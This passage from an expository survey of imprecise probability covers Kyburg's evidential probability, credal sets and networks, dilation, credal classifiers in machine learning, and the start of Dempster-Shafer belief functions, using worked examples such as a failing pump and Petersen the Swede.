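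3. *Cross product.* If the case came about in stages with known frequencies, combine them. Peden imagines 20 cards, 10 of them black, in two piles. One pile has 16 cards, including all the black ones, and the other has 4. A coin toss picks the pile. The probability of drawing a black card is ½ × 10/16 = 0.3125, not the 0.5 that holds for the cards as a whole.
4. *Strength.* Of the intervals that remain and don't conflict, use the most precise. If between 50 and 66 per cent of people in full-time work voted, and between 57 and 63 per cent of graduates did, the probability that a graduate in full-time work voted is [0.57, 0.63].

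The cross-product principle allows Kyburg's system to use Bayes' rule. In the virus example, all the percentages were known frequencies, so the system gives the same 0.87 as conditioning. Peden describes the theory's final form, which Kyburg published with Choh Man Teng in 2001, as giving priority first to known joint distributions, then to specificity, and then to precision.

Kyburg acknowledged that the strength principle was among the more controversial parts of his theory, because it can lead to using a wide class instead of a narrow one. He defended it with the example of a Mormon who applies for insurance. If the insurer has a precise death rate for the whole population, and only a vague rate for Mormons that is consistent with the general rate, the insurer may use the general rate. If the insurer knew that the Mormon rate was different, the two intervals would conflict and the insurer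 would use the rate for Mormons, the narrower class.

### When classes conflict

Ronald Loui, who worked with Kyburg at the University of Rochester, wrote the first program to apply these rules and described it in *Computing Reference Classes* (Loui, 2013), first presented in 1986. The program collects every class that contains the case and for which it has statistics, and sorts them by the precision of their intervals. It takes the most precise interval and looks for others that conflict with it. If that interval takes precedence over all of these, for instance because it comes from a narrower class, the program returns it. Otherwise it tries the next most precise interval.

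Loui's examples came from baseball. Suppose the Mets win between 40 and 80 per cent of their home games, and between 30 and 70 per cent of the games in which Keith Hernandez bats. The next game is both, and there are no records for the combination. Neither class contains the other, so neither interval can be used. Loui's remedy was to form every pair of a home game and a Hernandez game that had the same result, and find the share of these pairs that are wins. For exact proportions *x* and *y*, the share is

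$$\frac{xy}{xy + (1-x)(1-y)}$$

If the proportions are 0.7 and 0.6, the formula gives 0.78. But if the team wins 65 per cent of all its games, playing at home raises its chances a little and playing with Hernandez lowers them by about as much. If the two factors act independently, the answer should then be about 0.65. Kyburg endorsed Loui's approach for some years, then dropped it because of clear counterexamples.

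In 1991 he proposed using the *cover* instead, which is the narrowest interval that includes all the conflicting ones. Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg (2013), in *A Modification to Evidential Probability*, another paper from 1991, illustrate it with a hungry agent that has found some berries:

| Class of berries | Share that were good to eat |
|---|---|
| Red | 0.70 to 0.90 |
| From this region | 0.70 to 0.75 |
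| Soft | 0.35 to 0.45 |
| Picked on a rainy day | 0.30 to 0.50 |

The agent's berries belong to all four classes, and the cover is [0.30, 0.90]. Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg proposed discarding any interval that has a narrower one inside it before taking the cover. This removes the intervals for red berries and rainy days and leaves [0.35, 0.75]. They admitted that set theory guarantees neither result, since most red berries and most soft berries could be good even if most berries that are both red and soft are not.

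The rules can also produce sudden jumps, which Kyburg counted among the theory's weak points. Suppose one class gives [0.499, 0.501] and another gives [0.300, 0.502]. These do not conflict, so the first interval stands. If a few more records narrow the second to [0.300, 0.500], the two conflict, and the cover is [0.300, 0.501]. The extra data have made the resulting interval about a hundred times wider. Kyburg suggested rounding, which removes the conflict in this case. He added that anyone who needs the third decimal place should take the conflict as a reason to collect data on cases that belong to both classes.

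Artificial classes are a more serious problem. If the engineer's pump is grouped with 1,000 pumps known to have lasted the month, at most one of the 1,001 fails, so the class gives the very narrow interval [0, 0.001]. This conflicts with the records of pumps that showed the sign. Grouping the pump with 1,000 known failures gives [0.999, 1]. If both classes are allowed, the cover is [0, 1]. Thorn's *Two Problems of Direct Inference* lists such gerrymandered classes as one of two longstanding problems and notes that earlier theories had put off dealing with them. The other problem is how to handle uninformative frequencies, for which Thorn modifies Kyburg's approach.

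According to Peden, Kyburg and Teng defended the theory by letting users combine classes with "and" but not with "or", and by leaving the list of basic classes to judgement outside the theory. Two people with the same records but different lists can therefore get different intervals. This weakens the claim to objectivity, although a list of classes is easier to inspect and argue about than a prior.

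The method takes a lot of computing. A case with twenty known properties belongs to over a million combined classes, and Loui found that most of the work went into finding classes and establishing which contain which. Any piece of knowledge in the system may be relevant, so the program can do little of the work in advance. Loui thought the method suited diagnosis, where avoiding errors matters more than speed. Kyburg called it "computationally horrendous" and recommended other methods as shortcuts wherever they approximate its results.

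### The evidential corpus and the practical corpus

Kyburg's system replaces the single body of knowledge *K* used so far with two. The evidential corpus holds data, statistical generalizations and knowledge about errors. The practical corpus holds this evidence and every statement whose lower probability, relative to the evidential corpus, exceeds the acceptance level. Decisions use probabilities relative to the practical corpus. The system therefore performs direct inference twice, first to get from records to an accepted conclusion such as "between 10 and 34 per cent of these pumps fail", and then to get from that conclusion to a probability for this pump.

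A program cannot list the whole practical corpus, because every accepted statement has infinitely many logical consequences. It only has to check whether a given statement belongs when the question comes up. Anything that follows from a single accepted statement is also accepted, since it must be at least as probable. A conclusion that needs two accepted statements together is accepted only if their conjunction is probable enough. So although each ticket in a lottery is nearly certain to lose, Kyburg's system does not conclude that no ticket will win.

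He needed the conjunctions of pairs of evidence statements to reach the practical corpus, so he set a higher standard for evidence:

$$e = \sqrt{p}$$

If the acceptance level *p* is 0.95, the level for evidence is its square root, about 0.975. Two statements that meet this standard are both true with a probability of at least 0.95 if their errors are independent, and at least 0.949 if they are not. For three statements with independent errors, the minimum is only 0.926. Kyburg called the square root only plausible, and the argument gives no reason why two pieces of evidence should be enough.

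Kyburg pointed out that a system that adds its accepted conclusions to the evidence can never withdraw them, because a statement in the evidential corpus has a probability of 1 relative to that corpus. Suppose the engineer stored "the failure rate is between 0.10 and 0.34" as evidence, and then 30 of the next 50 pumps failed. The statement would keep its probability of 1 however many pumps failed. If the two corpora are separate, the evidence becomes 40 failures among 100 pumps, and the system replaces the old range with one of about 0.30 to 0.50. The separation also stops small risks of error from building up unnoticed. A conclusion that is 95 per cent probable given another conclusion, which is itself 95 per cent probable, may be only 90 per cent probable on the evidence.

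Kyburg argued that conditioning has no counterpart to this step, because it cannot raise a statement's probability to 1 unless the probability was 1 already. He was right about evidence that only supports a statement, but evidence that entails a statement does raise its probability to 1.

### Errors instead of uncertain evidence

The Bayesian engineer had two ways to handle the technician's "fifty-fifty" about a poor recording, and they led to opposite actions. Kyburg wrote that the worry about uncertain evidence was "not misplaced; it's just misconstrued." In his system, a piece of evidence is a plain statement, such as "the length is 23.4 metres, give or take 0.1", and it enters the evidential corpus because it is unlikely to be wrong. That judgment rests on a theory of error, which consists of statistics on how far readings depart from true values. The full system has four sets of sentences,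 because the theory of error and the records of observations are about numerals in laboratory notebooks, while the two main corpora are about the things measured. The two main corpora are enough for ordinary decisions.

For the recording, this means looking up how often pumps grind when this technician says "fifty-fifty". Without such records, the remark makes no difference, and the engineer uses the frequency for all pumps that show the warning sign. This avoids the ambiguity but ignores an opinion that may have been well informed.

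Kyburg gave the example of measuring a distance. The evidential corpus contains a reading of 23.40 and the fact that the method's errors are roughly normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05. He treated it as practically certain that an error falls within three standard deviations. If this is the only measurement and nothing about it is peculiar, the statement that the distance is between 23.25 and 23.55 enters the practical corpus. An engineer can then take that range for granted when designing a bridge.

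A second reading of 23.50 brings the average to 23.45. Averages of two readings have a standard deviation of about 0.035, so the range becomes 23.34 to 23.56. In Kyburg's last version, the evidential corpus already contains the statement that the distance is 23.00, so the practical corpus contains it too and the readings make no difference. But the reading of 23.40 is eight standard deviations from 23.00, which would make most engineers doubt that distance. Kyburg allowed people to question an evidential corpus by treating it as the practical corpus of a stricter one, but his paper gives no rule for when to do so.

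A Bayesian would use the whole normal distribution to design the bridge. Kyburg conjectured that this would become hopelessly complex in real situations. He also thought the distribution was too precise to take seriously, since for a reading of 23 cm with a standard deviation of 1 cm it gives a tiny probability to a negative distance. Software now makes the Bayesian calculation routine in many cases, so his objection about complexity is much weaker than it was.

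### Birds, ostriches and Nixon

The same rules produce default conclusions. If the evidential corpus contains "Tweety is a bird" and "practically all birds fly", the practical corpus contains "Tweety can fly". If we add that Tweety is an ostrich and that practically no ostriches fly, "Tweety cannot fly" replaces "Tweety can fly". Kyburg needed no special rule for exceptions, because the narrower class already takes precedence. In a later version of the example, Tweety is an emu, then is found to be a "flemu", an imaginary kind of emu that flies, so the first conclusion returns.

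Richard Nixon was both a Republican and a Quaker. Suppose practically no Republicans are pacifists and practically all Quakers are. From either fact about Nixon alone, the system would accept a conclusion about whether he was a pacifist. With both facts in the evidential corpus, it accepts neither conclusion, because the two classes conflict and neither contains the other.

These inferences don't hold in reverse. If practically all crows are black and Peter is not black, we can't be practically certain that Peter isn't a crow, because perhaps everything that isn't black is a crow. Kyburg also doubted that most textbook defaults should be accepted. Before betting that a random bird could fly, he wanted to know the odds, and a rough proportion of birds that fly is more useful for that than a default.

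### The interval for the pump

In *The Basic Bayesian Blunder*, Kyburg recalled the old distinction between direct inference, from a population to a sample, and inverse inference, from a sample to a population. Inverse inference seemed to require Bayes' rule, and therefore a prior. The pump example shows how Kyburg made inverse inferences without a prior.

The evidential corpus contains the 10 failures among 50 pumps. It also contains the mathematical fact that, whatever the true failure rate, at least 95 per cent of samples of 50 are typical of it. The engineer knows nothing that sets this sample apart from others, so by direct inference the lower probability that it is typical is 0.95. If it is typical, the true rate must lie in the confidence interval from about 0.10 to about 0.34. At an acceptance level of 0.95, the practical corpus therefore gains the statement that the failure rate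 is in this range. The engineer's pump comes from the same population, so its probability of failure is about [0.10, 0.34].

Statistics courses teach students not to interpret a confidence interval this way. Kyburg could allow it because his probabilities are relative to what someone knows, and the engineer knows of nothing that makes this sample special. If the engineer obtained a second sample, or a theory that predicted the failure rate, the argument would no longer hold without changes.

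At an acceptance level of 0.50, the same steps give about [0.16, 0.25]. This interval is narrower because it excludes more possible values of the true rate. If we allow for the possibility that the true rate lies outside the accepted range, the 95 per cent interval widens only to about [0.10, 0.37], but the 50 per cent interval widens to about [0.08, 0.63]. Ignoring that possibility is therefore a much larger simplification at the lower level. Kyburg tied the acceptance level to the stakes, so a level as low as 0.50 could sometimes be suitable.

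The flat prior's estimate of 0.21 lies inside both intervals. The estimate of 0.02 from the engineer with 10,000 imaginary pumps lies outside both, and Kyburg's theory rules it out. The intervals also reflect the amount of evidence, which a point probability does not. In Cheeseman's black box, the probability that the next digit is a 7 was 0.1 before and after 10,000 digits. Kyburg's interval narrows from [0, 1] to about [0.094, 0.106] at the 95 per cent level.

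### Petersen the Swede

Kyburg proved that for any finite set of statements and any body of knowledge, at least one function that obeys the ordinary probability axioms assigns each statement a value inside its interval. This keeps his intervals compatible with expected utility. In 1979 the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld objected that Shafer's belief functions came with no decision theory. Kyburg replied that any belief function also corresponds to a set of ordinary probability distributions, from which a system can calculate a lower and an upper expected utility for each action.

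He also reported that when new evidence arrives, there may be no ordinary probability function that fits the old intervals and, after conditioning on the evidence, also fits the new ones. Levi objected to this conflict with conditioning, and their long dispute centred on an example about a man called Petersen.

Ninety per cent of Swedes are Protestants, and Petersen is a Swede, so the probability that he is a Protestant is 0.9. Suppose we then learn that he comes from a town where either 85 or 95 per cent of Swedes are Protestants, but not which. The town's interval, [0.85, 0.95], contains 0.9, so the two don't conflict, and the strength principle keeps the probability at 0.9. Someone who updates by conditioning must instead average 0.85 and 0.95, weighting each figure by the probability that it is the right one for the town. That average is 0.9 only if the two figures are equally probable,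 but Kyburg's system gives each of them the interval [0, 1].

This is not yet a contradiction, since a Bayesian might consider the two figures equally probable. Now suppose that 30 per cent of Swedes sing in a choir. In the town, 20 per cent sing in a choir if the Protestant share is 85 per cent, and 60 per cent do if it is 95 per cent. Kyburg's probability that Petersen sings is 0.3, which a Bayesian can match only by giving the case with the higher figures a probability of 1/4. Matching the earlier 0.9 requires giving that case a probability of 1/2. So no probability function can agree with Kyburg now and, by conditioning, still agree with him whichever figures turn out to be true of the town.

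Kyburg concluded that conditioning is not the only legitimate way to update. He also criticized Levi's alternative in *Levi, Petersen, and Direct Inference* (2022), a paper from the early 1980s that went online much later. He argued that Levi's principle for combining chances and frequencies leads to trivial results when applied generally. For example, the share of Protestants in the class that contains only Petersen is either 0 or 1, so if a vague figure for a narrow class always displaced a precise figure for a wider one, every such probability would be [0, 1].

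*Kyburg, Levi, and Petersen*, a later paper by a third philosopher, concludes that Levi's objection is insufficient and that Kyburg failed to show anything wrong with Levi's way of choosing classes. On this view, the example exposes defects elsewhere in both systems, and the defect in Kyburg's is his account of how a body of knowledge gets its level.

Kyburg's system and Bayesian conditioning give different answers only when frequencies for similar towns are missing. If there were records of many such towns, and half of them had the higher figures, the cross-product principle would apply and the two methods would agree. Without those records, a Bayesian has to supply a number for the town, while Kyburg keeps using the figure for Swedes in general.

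### One number from inside the interval

Jon Williamson accepts that evidence constrains belief to a range, but thinks an agent should adopt a single probability function within it. Peden notes that Williamson and Gregory Wheeler used Kyburg's intervals to set the limits of this range. In *Justifying the principle of indifference*, Williamson (2018) argues from the assumption that evidence determines a convex set of probability functions, one that contains every mixture of any two of its members. He holds that the agent should adopt the member with the greatest *entropy*, roughly the one that spreads belief most evenly. When there are only two outcomes, this function gives each outcome the probability in its interval closest to 1/2.

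His argument concerns an agent who does not yet know what choices lie ahead, and so has to guess how much a wrong belief will cost. He assumes that fully believing a truth costs nothing, and that the cost rises as belief in the truth falls. The cost for one statement depends only on the belief in that statement, and costs on independent matters add up. These conditions force the loss from believing a true statement to degree *B* to be

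$$-k \log B$$

for some positive constant *k*. Williamson and his co-author Landes showed that the function with the greatest entropy, suitably generalized, minimizes the worst expected loss that the evidence allows. For the pump at the 95 per cent level, with *k* = 1 and natural logarithms, a belief of 0.34 has a worst expected loss of about 0.64. A belief of 0.20, the rate in the records, has a worst expected loss of about 0.69, which would occur if the true rate were 0.34.

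So the engineer should use 0.34 at an acceptance level of 0.95, and 0.25 at 0.50. It is odd that a stricter standard for accepting conclusions moves the estimated failure rate away from the recorded 0.20 and toward 1/2. Williamson also uses logarithmic loss as a stand-in for costs that are not yet known, but the engineer knows the costs of a failure and of the service.

Kyburg had objected to earlier maximum-entropy methods in 1986, citing serious difficulties that Seidenfeld had found. He said that the approach only moves the arbitrary choice into the language used to describe the possibilities, a difficulty that Cheeseman's example of a ship in the Atlantic also raises. For a new model of pump with no records, maximum entropy gives a probability of 1/2 that the pump fails within the month, or 2/3 if "fails this week" and "fails later in the month" count as separate possibilities. Kyburg's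 interval is [0, 1] either way, which gives the engineer no reason to prefer servicing the pump to leaving it alone.

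## Sets of probability functions updated by conditioning

Levi agreed with Kyburg that evidence often fails to single out one number, but he kept conditioning. He represented a state of belief by a *credal set*, a set of ordinary probability functions, and updated it by conditioning every member. If the set is $\mathcal{P}$ and the evidence is *E*, the new set is

$$\mathcal{P}_E = \{\, p(\cdot \mid E) : p \in \mathcal{P},\ p(E) > 0 \,\}$$

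The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each hold one precise opinion. A statement's lower probability is the lowest probability any member gives it, and its upper probability is the highest.

A committee consists of two engineers from the pump example, one with the flat prior and one with a prior equivalent to 50 earlier pumps with one failure. Their interval for the probability of failure is [0.02, 0.50] before they see any records, [0.11, 0.21] after 10 failures among 50 pumps, and [0.18, 0.20] after 100 among 500.

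Kyburg's system computes each interval from all its records, without using the previous interval. A credal set is updated by conditioning each of its functions, so the result depends on which functions were in the set at the start. The two approaches give different answers for Petersen, whose town is either 85 or 95 per cent Protestant. Kyburg's system keeps the probability that he is a Protestant at 0.9, but with a credal set that allows every weighting of the two figures, it widens to [0.85, 0.95].

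*Towards a Normative Theory of Scientific Evidence* (Sher, 1990) describes a program inspired by Kyburg and Loui and lists conflict with conditioning among the program's difficulties. In Sher's example, a poker player, Harry, lit his pipe in 9 of 30 hands and had two pair in 5 of 40 others. From these records, the program gives the probability of two pair when the pipe is lit as [0, 0.417]. Harry then lights his pipe in six more hands and has two pair in five of them, and the program's figure becomes 0.725, well outside the old interval. If Harry's rates were fixed in every probability function in a credal set, conditioning on the six hands would change nothing. Learning from those hands requires functions that spread probability over possible rates, which reintroduces priors.

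### Buying and selling prices

Kyburg's interval determines which prices for a ticket are irrational, whereas the interval in the statistician Peter Walley's theory determines which trades a person is committed to. *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems* (Walley, 1996) defines the lower probability of an event as the highest price below which the person will always buy a ticket that pays 1 if the event occurs. The upper probability is the lowest price above which the person will always sell one. Someone whose interval for the pump's failure is [0.11, 0.21] will buy at 0.10 and sell at 0.22, but at 0.15 the theory leaves the choice open. Bayesians assume that the two prices are equal, which Walley called the "dogma of precision".

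Many writers on artificial intelligence had treated lower and upper probabilities as bounds on a precise probability not yet worked out. Walley rejected this reading, arguing that most problems have no such number. He compared the interval to the statement that Aristotle lived between 400 and 300 BC, which could be made more precise but not narrowed to a single moment. Levi likewise distinguished a person who has a precise opinion but cannot state it from one whose opinion is indeterminate. Elga's *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, which argues against this view, quotes Levi as saying that indeterminacy can come from "a very clear and cool judgment" that a number would be arbitrary.

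Lower and upper probabilities can be derived from judgements that contain no numbers, which was Walley's reply to the common objection that giving two numbers takes twice as much precision as giving one. Suppose someone judges that a football match is no more likely than not to end in a win for the home team, that a win is at least as probable as a draw, and that a draw is at least as probable as a loss. The probability functions that fit these judgements form a triangle. At one corner a win and a draw each have a probability of 1/2, at another a win has 1/2 and the other two results have 1/4 each, and at the third all the results are equally probable. The interval for a win is therefore [1/3, 1/2]. Maximum entropy would assign 1/3 to each result, as it would without any of these judgements.

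The system has to store the triangle, not only the intervals derived from it. Walley (1999) showed this in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability* with an example in which we learn that the home team did not lose. Conditioning the triangle on this gives a win a lower probability of 1/2, as it should, since a win was judged at least as probable as a draw. But the intervals also allow probabilities of 1/3 for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 1/6 for a loss, which violate that judgement, so a program that kept only the intervals would give a win a lower probability of 2/5.

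### Balanced evidence and scant evidence

A system with point probabilities will probably give heads a probability of 0.5 both for a coin that has landed heads in about half of very many tosses and for a coin that nobody has ever tossed. The philosopher James Joyce argued that this hides the difference between balanced evidence and missing evidence. A credal set can give heads a probability of 0.5 for the tested coin and the interval [0, 1] for the untested one.

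Bayesians answer, as Cheeseman did with his black box, that the difference appears in how far new tosses would move each probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia accepts this but notes that it doesn't justify many people's preference for betting on the tested coin, because both bets have the same expected value.

However, the width of an interval is only a rough guide to the amount of evidence. If two equally reliable witnesses say that a coin is biased, one toward heads and the other toward tails, the interval is wide although there is plenty of evidence. Joyce gives an example of the opposite, a narrow interval with little evidence. An urn holds coins of unknown bias, and for every coin that favours heads there is another that favours tails equally. A coin drawn from the urn could have any bias, but every probability function that respects the symmetry gives heads a probability of exactly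 0.5.

### Mixtures and independence

Levi required credal sets to be *convex*, meaning that if two functions belong to the set, so does every weighted average of them. He did so because he regarded such averages as permissible ways to settle a conflict between the two functions. Kyburg and Pittarelli argued in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013, from the early 1990s) that this requirement admits functions that contradict what the agent knows.

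Their agent knows that the tosses of a coin are independent and that the probability of heads is between 0.1 and 0.5. For two tosses, the ends of that range give these probabilities:

| | Two heads | Heads, tails | Tails, heads | Two tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads at 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Heads at 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average of the two | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.53 |

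In the bottom row, each toss has a 0.30 probability of heads. If the tosses were independent, the probability of two heads would be 0.09, not 0.13. The average belongs to Levi's set, but under it the tosses are not independent.

An agent who bets at the averaged odds loses money in the long run. At those odds, $13 is a fair price to pay for a ticket that returns $100 on two heads, and $25.50 is a fair price at which to sell one that returns $150 on heads followed by tails. If the true probability of heads is *p*, the agent's average gain from the two trades is

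$$250p^2 - 150p + 12.5$$

which is zero at 0.1 and 0.5 and negative everywhere between. At 0.3 the agent loses $10 a time on average.

The argument counts against anyone who may act on any one member of the set, as Levi's rule for choice allows, but not against Walley's prices. The lower probability of two heads is 0.01, so Walley's agent is committed to buying the first ticket only at prices below $1, and the theory requires nothing at $13. Adding averages to a set never changes these commitments, since the expected value of a bet under an average of two functions lies between its expected values under the two. Kyburg and Pittarelli preferred to drop convexity and keep only the functions that satisfy every known constraint.

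### Networks whose tables are sets

Independence matters because networks depend on it. A *credal network* is a Bayesian network whose tables hold sets of distributions. Suppose experts can say only that 15 to 35 per cent of pumps with the warning sign have worn bearings, and that 60 to 80 per cent of those will fail within a month. The rest of the earlier pump network stays the same. If the engineer hears grinding and asks how probable failure is, the network returns a lower probability of 0.37 and an upper probability of 0.66.

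To find these bounds, a program can combine the endpoints of the two ranges into four ordinary networks and solve each one. The answers are 0.37, 0.48, 0.49 and 0.66, so the program reports 0.37 and 0.66. *Inference with Seperately Specified Sets of Probabilities in Credal Networks* (2013) notes that the extreme values always occur at such combinations of endpoints. But the number of combinations grows quickly, and *Inference in Polytrees with Sets of Probabilities* (2012) describes a small network with $4^{18}$ of them, or about 69 billion.

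Better algorithms avoid listing them all, but only up to a point. In an ordinary Bayesian network, exact inference is quick if the network is a *polytree*, meaning that at most one path joins any two nodes. Credal networks lose most of this advantage:

| Shape of credal network | Difficulty of exact inference |
|---|---|
| Polytree, yes-or-no variables | Polynomial time |
| Tree, variables with up to three values | NP-hard |
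| Polytree in general | NP-complete |
| Any network | $\mathrm{NP^{PP}}$-complete |

Polynomial time means that the work grows manageably with the size of the network. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for NP-hard or NP-complete problems. *Propositional and Relational Bayesian Networks Associated with Imprecise and Qualitative Probabilistic Assesments* (2012) proves the result in the last row, that the general problem is as hard as finding the most probable values of some variables in an ordinary network while averaging over the others. It also identifies an exception. If the variables are yes-or-no, the parts of the network with loops have precise tables, and these parts connect to one another as a polytree, inference takes about as much computation as in an ordinary network of the same shape. A designer can therefore use imprecise tables in some places without making inference much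 harder, but not in others.

The table assumes *strong independence*, under which every corner of the set treats the relevant variables as independent. *Independence Concepts for Convex Sets of Probabilities* (2013) compares this with other definitions. A weaker definition, *epistemic irrelevance*, requires only that learning the value of one variable leaves the lower and upper probabilities of another unchanged. Inference under epistemic irrelevance is tractable in trees, but *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* (2013) shows that it is still NP-hard in polytrees with three-valued variables. The paper also shows that the two definitions give the same answers for prediction in chain-like networks, so the fast tree algorithm for epistemic irrelevance can be used there under either definition.

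Under the weaker definition, the last variable in a chain of three can carry information about the first even when the middle one is known, although it should not. *Epistemic irrelevance in credal nets* (2010) gives a chain where this happens, and where observing the last variable widens the interval for the first.

### When news widens an interval

This widening is called *dilation*, and it can occur without a network. Someone is about to toss a fair coin, and you know nothing about some statement X, so your credal set gives heads probability 0.5 and X the interval [0, 1]. An honest informant who knows whether X is true looks at the result and tells you only that the coin landed heads if and only if X is true. Your probability for heads then widens from 0.5 to the interval [0, 1].

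The arithmetic is short. Take a member of the set that gives X the probability *x* and treats the coin as independent of X. The news can be true in two ways, heads with X true (probability $x/2$) and tails with X false (probability $(1-x)/2$), which add up to 1/2. So

$$P(\text{heads} \mid \text{news}) = \frac{x/2}{1/2} = x$$

and *x* runs from 0 to 1 across the set. Had the informant said the opposite, the answer would have been $1 - x$, which covers the same range. Whatever you hear, you lose the 0.5.

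The philosopher Roger White thought this showed that something was wrong with credal sets. The news seems irrelevant to the coin, and if you already know that your interval will be [0, 1] by the end of the conversation, it is hard to see why your probability should be 0.5 now.

Defenders reply that the news is irrelevant only to a member with *x* = 1/2. A member who is nearly sure of X should take it as strong evidence of heads, and one who is nearly sure that X is false should take it as strong evidence of tails. People with those opinions would disagree about the coin after hearing the news, and nobody would accuse any of them of a mistake. Defenders also point out that the two possible announcements lead to different sets, though the intervals for heads match. The member who gives heads 0.9 after one announcement gives it 0.1 after the other. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*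 (2017) adds that the same set may dilate under one updating rule and not under another.

These replies explain why the members move apart, but a practical problem remains. Before the news, Walley's agent would buy a ticket on heads at 0.40. Afterwards it isn't committed to buying at any price, and it knew this in advance. *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014) gives a general version, in which observing one variable, whatever its value, destroys everything the agent knew about another. Such an agent can do better by ignoring the news, which never happens with a single probability function updated by conditioning. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) proposes adding further levels of confidence above the set as a remedy, though the case for it rests partly on a conjecture.

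Kyburg's rules handle the example differently. After the news, heads and X are known to be both true or both false, so they must have the same probability. The coin's frequency of 0.5 is consistent with the interval [0, 1] for X and more precise, so both statements get 0.5. A Bayesian who had given X a probability of 0.9 would instead keep that value and raise heads to 0.9. It is odd for a coin toss to determine the probability of X, but no odder than for X to change the probability of heads.

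### Learning from complete ignorance

If a credal set initially gives an event the probability interval [0, 1], conditioning may never narrow it. Suppose that the set's members include every possible opinion about a coin's bias, and that the coin then lands heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. Each member moves toward 0.5, but some were initially so concentrated around another value that they hardly move. For any number between 0 and 1, some member still gives it as the probability of heads on the next toss. Joyce accepted this result, arguing that someone who knows nothing about the coin also doesn't know what the tosses would show about it.

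Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, proved that leaving out the extreme opinions isn't enough. Suppose each member must start with a probability of heads between 0.1 and 0.9 and must not exclude any range of biases. One such member has a prior equivalent to 6,500 earlier tosses with 5,500 heads, so it starts at 0.85. After the 1,000 tosses it gives heads

$$\frac{5500 + 500}{6500 + 1000} = 0.80$$

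A similar member exists for every value between 0.1 and 0.9, so the interval never becomes narrower than it was at the start.

Vallinder suggests that a set will learn if its priors are equivalent to α heads and β tails, with α/β between 1/*m* and *m* for some fixed *m*. This seems to be a mistake, because the condition limits only where members start, and his own proof shows that members with enough imaginary tosses will stay there. A limit on α + β does work. If no member's prior counts for more than two imaginary tosses, the 1,000 real ones bring the interval to about [0.499, 0.501]. For the pump, the same limit gives [0.19, 0.23].

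That interval is much narrower than Kyburg's [0.10, 0.34] from the same records because the two cover different things. Kyburg's interval covers the failure rates that the sample doesn't rule out. The credal interval covers only the differences between the probability functions in the set, each of which has already averaged over the possible rates. Kyburg's system also starts at [0, 1], but it can move to a narrower interval because it accepts a statistical conclusion from the sample instead of conditioning.

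The limit of two is a choice that the evidence does not determine. Vallinder concludes that imprecise Bayesians must let the starting set be largely subjective, which removes much of their advantage over Bayesians with one prior. Walley was unworried. He thought complete ignorance was a trivial state from which nobody should expect much, and that starting sets close to it can give sensible results. Bradley (2022) also argues in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that a large class of credal sets avoids the difficulty.

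### Credal sets in machine learning

Recent work in machine learning applies credal sets to classifiers and judges the sets by whether they contain the true class probabilities. This requires data that give a probability for each class. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cat and truck. Many people have labelled each test photograph, and the paper treats the share who chose each class as the true probability of that class.

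*Coverage* is the fraction of photographs for which the people's distribution lies inside the predicted set. *Efficiency* is one minus the average width of the intervals for the classes. Because of the averaging, efficiency can be misleadingly high. If a classifier rules out every class except cat and dog, but gives "cat" the interval [0, 1], then "dog" also has the interval [0, 1] and the other eight intervals have a width of 0. Its efficiency is 0.8, though it gives no information about whether the photograph shows a cat or a dog.

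Several of these methods keep every hypothesis that explains the data nearly as well as the best one, and a plausibility level sets the cutoff. For the pump, the best-fitting failure rate is 0.20. At a level of 0.2, the method would keep each rate that makes the records at least a fifth as probable as 0.20 does, which gives about [0.11, 0.31]. At 0.8 the interval is about [0.16, 0.24], and at 0 it is [0, 1]. These methods avoid the trouble with starting from ignorance because they drop stubborn hypotheses that predict badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions a similar change to the updating rule as a possible cure. However, these methods give up the principle that learning consists only of conditioning every member of the set.

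*Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) compared such methods on CIFAR-10 and on ChaosNLI, a set of sentence pairs on which human judges often disagree. On CIFAR-10, the paper's method gave better combinations of coverage and efficiency than the rival method CreRL at high coverage, and did about as well at medium coverage. Its main advantage is that users can choose almost any level of coverage, while most of the rival methods could reach only high or only low coverage.

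Other methods use *conformal prediction*, which uses errors on held-out cases to set the size of a prediction set so that the true answers for new cases fall inside it at a chosen rate. *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (2025) describes a method that builds a credal set around a small model's prediction and uses a larger model's predictions to set its size. The calibration is only as good as the larger model, whose probabilities may be wrong.

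*probly* (2026), a software library for such methods, also computes calibration error as the distance between the average prediction of several models and the true distribution. If the models average 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog" where people divide 0.6 to 0.4, the distance is 0.1. This measures the accuracy of the average but does not evaluate the set around it. *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) draws on a proof that no score for imprecise probabilities is strictly proper, meaning that reporting one's actual belief always earns a better expected score than any other report, though many such scores exist for point probabilities. A developer using a credal set has to decide how much precision to give up for a given gain in coverage.

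## Belief functions

A credal set represents ignorance by holding many probability functions at once. A belief function uses a single distribution of weight, but can assign some of the weight to a group of possibilities without dividing it among them. The statistician Arthur Dempster devised the mathematics in the late 1960s while looking for a way to draw statistical conclusions without a prior. Shafer (2016), in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, recalls that he found the rules of probability convincing for frequencies but not for degrees of belief. He therefore adopted Dempster's calculus for other kinds of evidence, such as testimony, and published the result in a 1976 book.

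### Masses, belief and plausibility

The theory starts from a list of possibilities, exactly one of which is true. Each set of possibilities *A* receives a number $m(A)$, its *mass*, and the masses sum to 1. A mass on a set supports the set as a whole and nothing more specific. *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, a 1984 chapter on the theory's relevance to MYCIN, uses the example of a patient whose jaundice may come from hepatitis, cirrhosis, gallstones or pancreatic cancer. A finding may point to a cause inside the liver, which supports "hepatitis or cirrhosis" without favouring either. If that pair gets a mass of 0.6, the other 0.4 goes to the whole list, to allow for the possibility that the finding is irrelevant to the case.

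Each statement then has two numbers. Its *belief* adds up the masses that guarantee it, and its *plausibility* adds up the masses that do not rule it out:

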